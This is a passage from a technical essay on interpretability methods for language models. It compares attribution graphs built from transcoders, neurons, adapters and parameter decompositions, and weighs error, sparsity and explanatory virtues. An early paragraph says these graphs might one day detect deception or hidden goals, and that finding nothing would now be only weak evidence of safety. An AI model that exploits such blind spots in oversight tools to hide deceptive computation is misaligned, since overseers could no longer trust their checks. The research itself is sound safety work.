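Most graphs are less clear than this one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is a rough judgement that did not use these four conditions. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they found no features for a planned rhyme, and they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned ahead or the transcoder had failed to capture the planned words.

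Errors are a more serious problem for negative conclusions of this kind. Researchers can show that a step contributed to an answer by finding it and testing it, but to show that the model did not take a step, they also have to rule out that it is hidden in the errors. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares models of four sizes and finds that one type of circuit is missing from the smallest. Before accepting this, the researchers sensibly checked how often the replacement model chose the same next token as the original. The two matched 98.7 per cent of the time, so it is unlikely that a poor replacement model was hiding the circuit.

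Researchers have no such assurance for most prompts. Lindsey and colleagues hope that people will eventually use graphs to check models for deception or hidden goals. But they warn that, for now, finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

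## Whether a smaller error makes a better explanation

Making a graph's errors smaller helps when nothing else changes, because fewer contrasts then depend on error nodes, which may contain steps that nobody has found. But researchers reduce errors by choosing different units, a different kind of transcoder, a larger dictionary or a less heavily pruned graph, and each choice also affects how readable the graph is or how well it matches the original model.

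### Graphs made of neurons

The simplest way to avoid reconstruction errors is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so the graph needs no error nodes and, before pruning, has replacement and completeness scores of 1. But Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 at every token position, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. A graph of these neurons may be too hard to read to be useful, even with perfect scores.

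Most researchers turned away from neurons for this reason. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons deserve another look. They searched for a small set of neurons that would preserve Llama's preference for the correct verb form, as in "The parents are", while they held all the other neurons at average values. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Much of the improvement came from a change in what they counted. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier comparisons had counted the entries of that vector, each of which combines many neurons. Counting the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

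But the arrows in such a graph are less exact than those between transcoder features. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities, and there is no unique way to divide credit for a product between its factors. Suppose the factors are 2 and 3. Removing either one removes the product of 6, so crediting each factor with its full effect would give a total of 12. The researchers halve each factor's credit to 3, which makes the total right but is only a convention. A transcoder feature's input is a plain sum, so this problem doesn't arise.

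Reading the graph is still difficult. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing the groups changed the model's top answer in five cases out of six. But even some of the 23 chosen neurons have odd descriptions. One in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The six groups also leave out 91 per cent of the circuit's neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

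The same team then automated the interpretation in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their program records which words of the prompt each neuron's activation depends on and which answers the neuron promotes. It groups neurons with similar records, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. To score a description, another model tries to predict the group's record from it. On questions about state capitals, the program's descriptions of what a group responds to scored about as well as human ones, with mean correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. Its descriptions of how a group affects the answer scored better than human ones, at 0.81 against 0.65, though the program kept the best of several attempts, which probably helped.

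This work weakens the case against neurons, since groups of them may be readable even when the individual neurons are not. But a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, and the descriptions cover only one family of questions. A graph of neurons has no error nodes, but its descriptions still leave some things unexplained, which the replacement and completeness scores don't measure.

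### Chains that collapse into one feature

Cross-layer transcoders get much higher replacement scores than single-layer ones, mostly because their paths are shorter. Whether a shorter path makes a better explanation depends on what the missing steps did.

Some steps in a chain of features may do little more than repeat earlier information. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture that later layers outweigh old information with larger contributions instead of deleting it. To keep "Copenhagen" readable, the model would then have to write it again layer after layer. A single cross-layer feature can represent all this repetition. It also makes the graph less fragile, because in a chain of seven single-layer features, one missing feature breaks the path back to the prompt.

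But the single-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains more than repetition. The Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may also contain this loop, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

An invented example shows why this matters. Let $C_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ be the strengths of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" at layer $\ell$, and suppose that each layer adds half of each to the other:

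$$C_{\ell+1}=C_\ell+\tfrac{1}{2}D_\ell, \qquad D_{\ell+1}=D_\ell+\tfrac{1}{2}C_\ell .$$

If "Copenhagen" starts at 4 and "Denmark" at 0, then over four layers "Copenhagen" goes 4, 4, 5, 7 and "Denmark" goes 0, 2, 4, 6.5. One cross-layer Copenhagen feature could supply 4, 4, 5 and 7 directly, with no reconstruction error. But if we set "Denmark" to zero at layer 3, "Copenhagen" reaches only 5 at layer 4 in the model with the loop. The cross-layer version still predicts 7, because its Copenhagen feature receives nothing from "Denmark".

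Researchers could look for the loop by suppressing the Denmark features partway through the original model and checking whether the Copenhagen features weaken. Without that test, they can't rule out that the single-layer transcoders introduced the loop. More general tests don't favour either design. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in local replacement models of both kinds, the directions of the changes matched the original model about equally well. The single-layer version had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries its errors then built up slightly faster.

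### Larger dictionaries

Training a transcoder with more features lowers the reconstruction error, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it also raises automated scores for how interpretable the features are. But the features become narrower, which is called feature splitting. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and such features seemed less general in larger dictionaries. A narrow feature may also take over some of a general feature's cases, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles.

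Feature splitting can improve the explanation of each answer while making it harder to see what the answers have in common. If twelve graphs trace "during" to different features, a reader can't tell whether the model has one mechanism for producing the word or several. Researchers can group the features by hand, but different prompts activate different members of the group, so it is still hard to study whether a mechanism is general.

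Larger dictionaries also did slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions. After a perturbation, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model were slightly less similar in direction for the largest dictionaries. The mismatch in the size of the changes was more serious, and it was also worse for larger dictionaries. Error therefore fell on ordinary text but rose under intervention, which is possible because transcoders are trained only to reduce error on ordinary text.

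Splitting may not continue indefinitely. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. In hierarchies, such as places within larger places, some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes alongside the narrower ones.

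This is encouraging for researchers who want both small errors and general features. But Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active features must be suitable. They also studied autoencoders on embeddings, not transcoders in a model that generates text. Nobody has shown that a general "during" feature would return in a large enough transcoder.

### Different dictionaries with no error

Even if the error were zero, the features might not be the ones the model uses. As Shi and colleagues point out, accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different explanations of the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which all the vectors lie along one line.

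Take vectors of the form $(a, 0, 0)$, where $a$ is positive. The natural dictionary has one feature, $(1, 0, 0)$, with activation $a$. But a dictionary with the two features

$$(0.5,\ 0.87,\ 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.5,\ -0.87,\ 0)$$

works equally well if both have activation $a$, because the second entries cancel. So does a dictionary with $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$. All three reconstruct every vector perfectly (0.87 is rounded), yet the features in the two tilted dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Tilting them further brings the similarity as close to zero as we like. There are infinitely many such dictionaries.

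Removing features would not reveal the problem and might make it worse. Removing one of the tilted features leaves $(0.5a, -0.87a, 0)$, which points mostly in a direction where the data never varied. The model may react strongly to this vector. We would then conclude that the feature was important, even though the model reacted only because we had broken a cancellation.

Something similar happens in real models. A few of a language model's activations can be so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked an autoencoder's features by how much damage removing them did. Of the top 50 features, 47 had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Most of the unmatched features were partly aligned with the dominant direction, like the tilted features above.

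The researchers then added a penalty on the total size of the activations. Tilted features need more total activation than a single aligned one ($2a$ instead of $a$ in the example), so the penalty discourages them. The share of top features with a match in another run rose from 6 to 95 per cent, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. Comparing the autoencoders by error alone would have given no reason to prefer the much more reproducible ones.

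A dominant direction can also make the error look smaller than it is. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan did not test transcoders, but the huge activations come from early MLPs, so transcoders for those layers must reproduce them too.

Requiring sparsity rules out some of the alternatives. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's vectors are sums of a few features, in suitably distinct directions, and that every combination of features occurs. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size can then reconstruct the vectors exactly with as few active features, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active features on some inputs. For example, a dictionary with an entry for "tree by a sidewalk" but none for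 "tree" needs a second entry to cancel the sidewalk when it describes a tree in a field. The tilted features don't contradict this theorem, because they use two active features where one would be enough.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, with some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate yet activate different features on the same input. Two attribution graphs for one prompt could then contain different nodes, even with the same dictionary and equally small errors. Nelson and colleagues' redesigned autoencoders improve both accuracy and consistency, but a low error is only one of four conditions they give for consistent results. The others are that the training data is dense enough, that features which occur together are distinct enough, and that features occur in varied enough combinations.

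### Pruning

Researchers deliberately increase the unexplained share when they prune a graph, because the scores count the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs at four levels of pruning for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column of the table is the gain in completeness divided by the number of extra nodes.

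| Nodes kept | Completeness score | Gain per extra node, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. Expanding the graph to 236 nodes adds 17 points of completeness but makes it more than four times as large, and the last 99 nodes add only 4 points. For most readers, the graph with 55 nodes is surely the better explanation, and anyone who needs a missing feature can look it up in the full graph. An error node's contents can't be recovered this way, so losing completeness to error nodes is more serious than losing the same amount by leaving out features.

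The researchers chose the default by hand as a compromise, and it ignores what anyone wants to explain. Because pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence, it may keep features that explain only why the model wrote an acronym and remove one that determined whether it wrote "SG" or "SC". Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing families of prompts and setting aside the features active on all of them. That would come closer to pruning by relevance to a contrast.

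### Moving the remainder elsewhere

Other designs neither shrink the error nor discard it, but change which part of the computation goes unexplained. The transcoder adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* leave the whole of the base model's MLPs unexplained and learn only what later training added:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x).$$

The target is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The adapter $T$ uses only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical full transcoder. Putting the base model's MLPs into the reasoning model changed its most likely next token 28.5 per cent of the time. Adding the densest adapter reduced this to 9.2 per cent, close to the 8.5 per cent from retraining the MLPs directly. On reasoning benchmarks,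 adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gained from the training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Unlike an error node, the unexplained part of this design is recalculated when an intervention changes its input. Suppose the base MLP squares its input and training added twice the input, which the adapter reproduces exactly. For an input of 3, the output is 9 + 6 = 15. If an intervention raises the input to 4, the output is 16 + 8 = 24, which is correct. Holding the unexplained 9 constant, as a local replacement model does with its errors, would give 9 + 8 = 17.

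The adapters helped answer a limited question. The researchers traced the model's use of words like "Wait" to 2.4 per cent of the adapter's features. Removing these features cut responses to less than half their length without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The adapters do not explain how the base model does mathematics, and they don't cover changes to attention. A full transcoder with a moderate error would be less accurate about the effects of the training but would explain more of the model.

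Parameter decomposition moves the remainder into the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}+\Delta .$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction in its output, $u_c$. Unlike an error vector, which researchers must recompute for every prompt, $\Delta$ is the same on all prompts, so its effect changes with the input in the way needed to match the real weights.

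Training also tests the pieces more severely than it tests a transcoder's features. On each input, only a few pieces should matter, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Training searches for the removals that change the output most. This should discourage splitting. Suppose a decomposition had separate pieces for poodles and beagles, each containing everything the model needs to recognize a dog. On a sentence about a poodle, the beagle piece should be unnecessary, but leaving it in would add the dog information a second time and change the output. In a small four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than with transcoders and a better balance between sparsity and accuracy.

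They can also draw attribution graphs of these pieces, but they don't consider the graphs complete explanations, because the graphs still don't show how a node's inputs combine. That gap would remain even if $\Delta$ were zero.

### Weighing several virtues

The size of the error does not settle which explanation is better, so researchers need other criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams that explained how the same model performed the same task. Their explanations both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from several schools in the philosophy of science and single out three as the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

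Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone devised it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve

$$\log P(x_T\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $x_T$ is the data it was fitted to and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. The idea is that people should not be able to rescue a good explanation from contrary evidence by adjusting it.

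By these standards, error nodes contribute almost nothing to an explanation. They make a graph's outputs match the model's no matter which features the graph uses, so a graph that relies on them for accuracy is very easy to vary. They are not fruitful either, because each error is specific to one prompt. The quality of the explanation depends on how well the features predict the model's behavior on new prompts and the effects of interventions, so a smaller error is valuable only if it improves those predictions.

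Simplicity is harder to apply because there are several ways to measure it. If we count entities, an error node and a feature each count as one. If we measure description length, an error node in Gemma-3-4B-it takes 2,560 numbers, while a feature already in the dictionary takes only its name and activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that counting entities treats complex and simple things alike, so description length seems the better measure here.

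They also regard simplicity as a sign of truth, whereas Craver and Kaplan treat it as a convenience that doesn't make a model more explanatory. The tilted features support the first view, because the dictionary that used fewer active features was also the natural one. The Copenhagen and Denmark example supports the second, because the shorter path may be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi advise preferring the explanation with more virtues, all else being equal, but in the Copenhagen example simplicity may conflict with accuracy about interventions. If suppressing the Denmark features did weaken the Copenhagen features in the original model, researchers should prefer the longer graph for any question that depends on the loop, even though its replacement score is lower.
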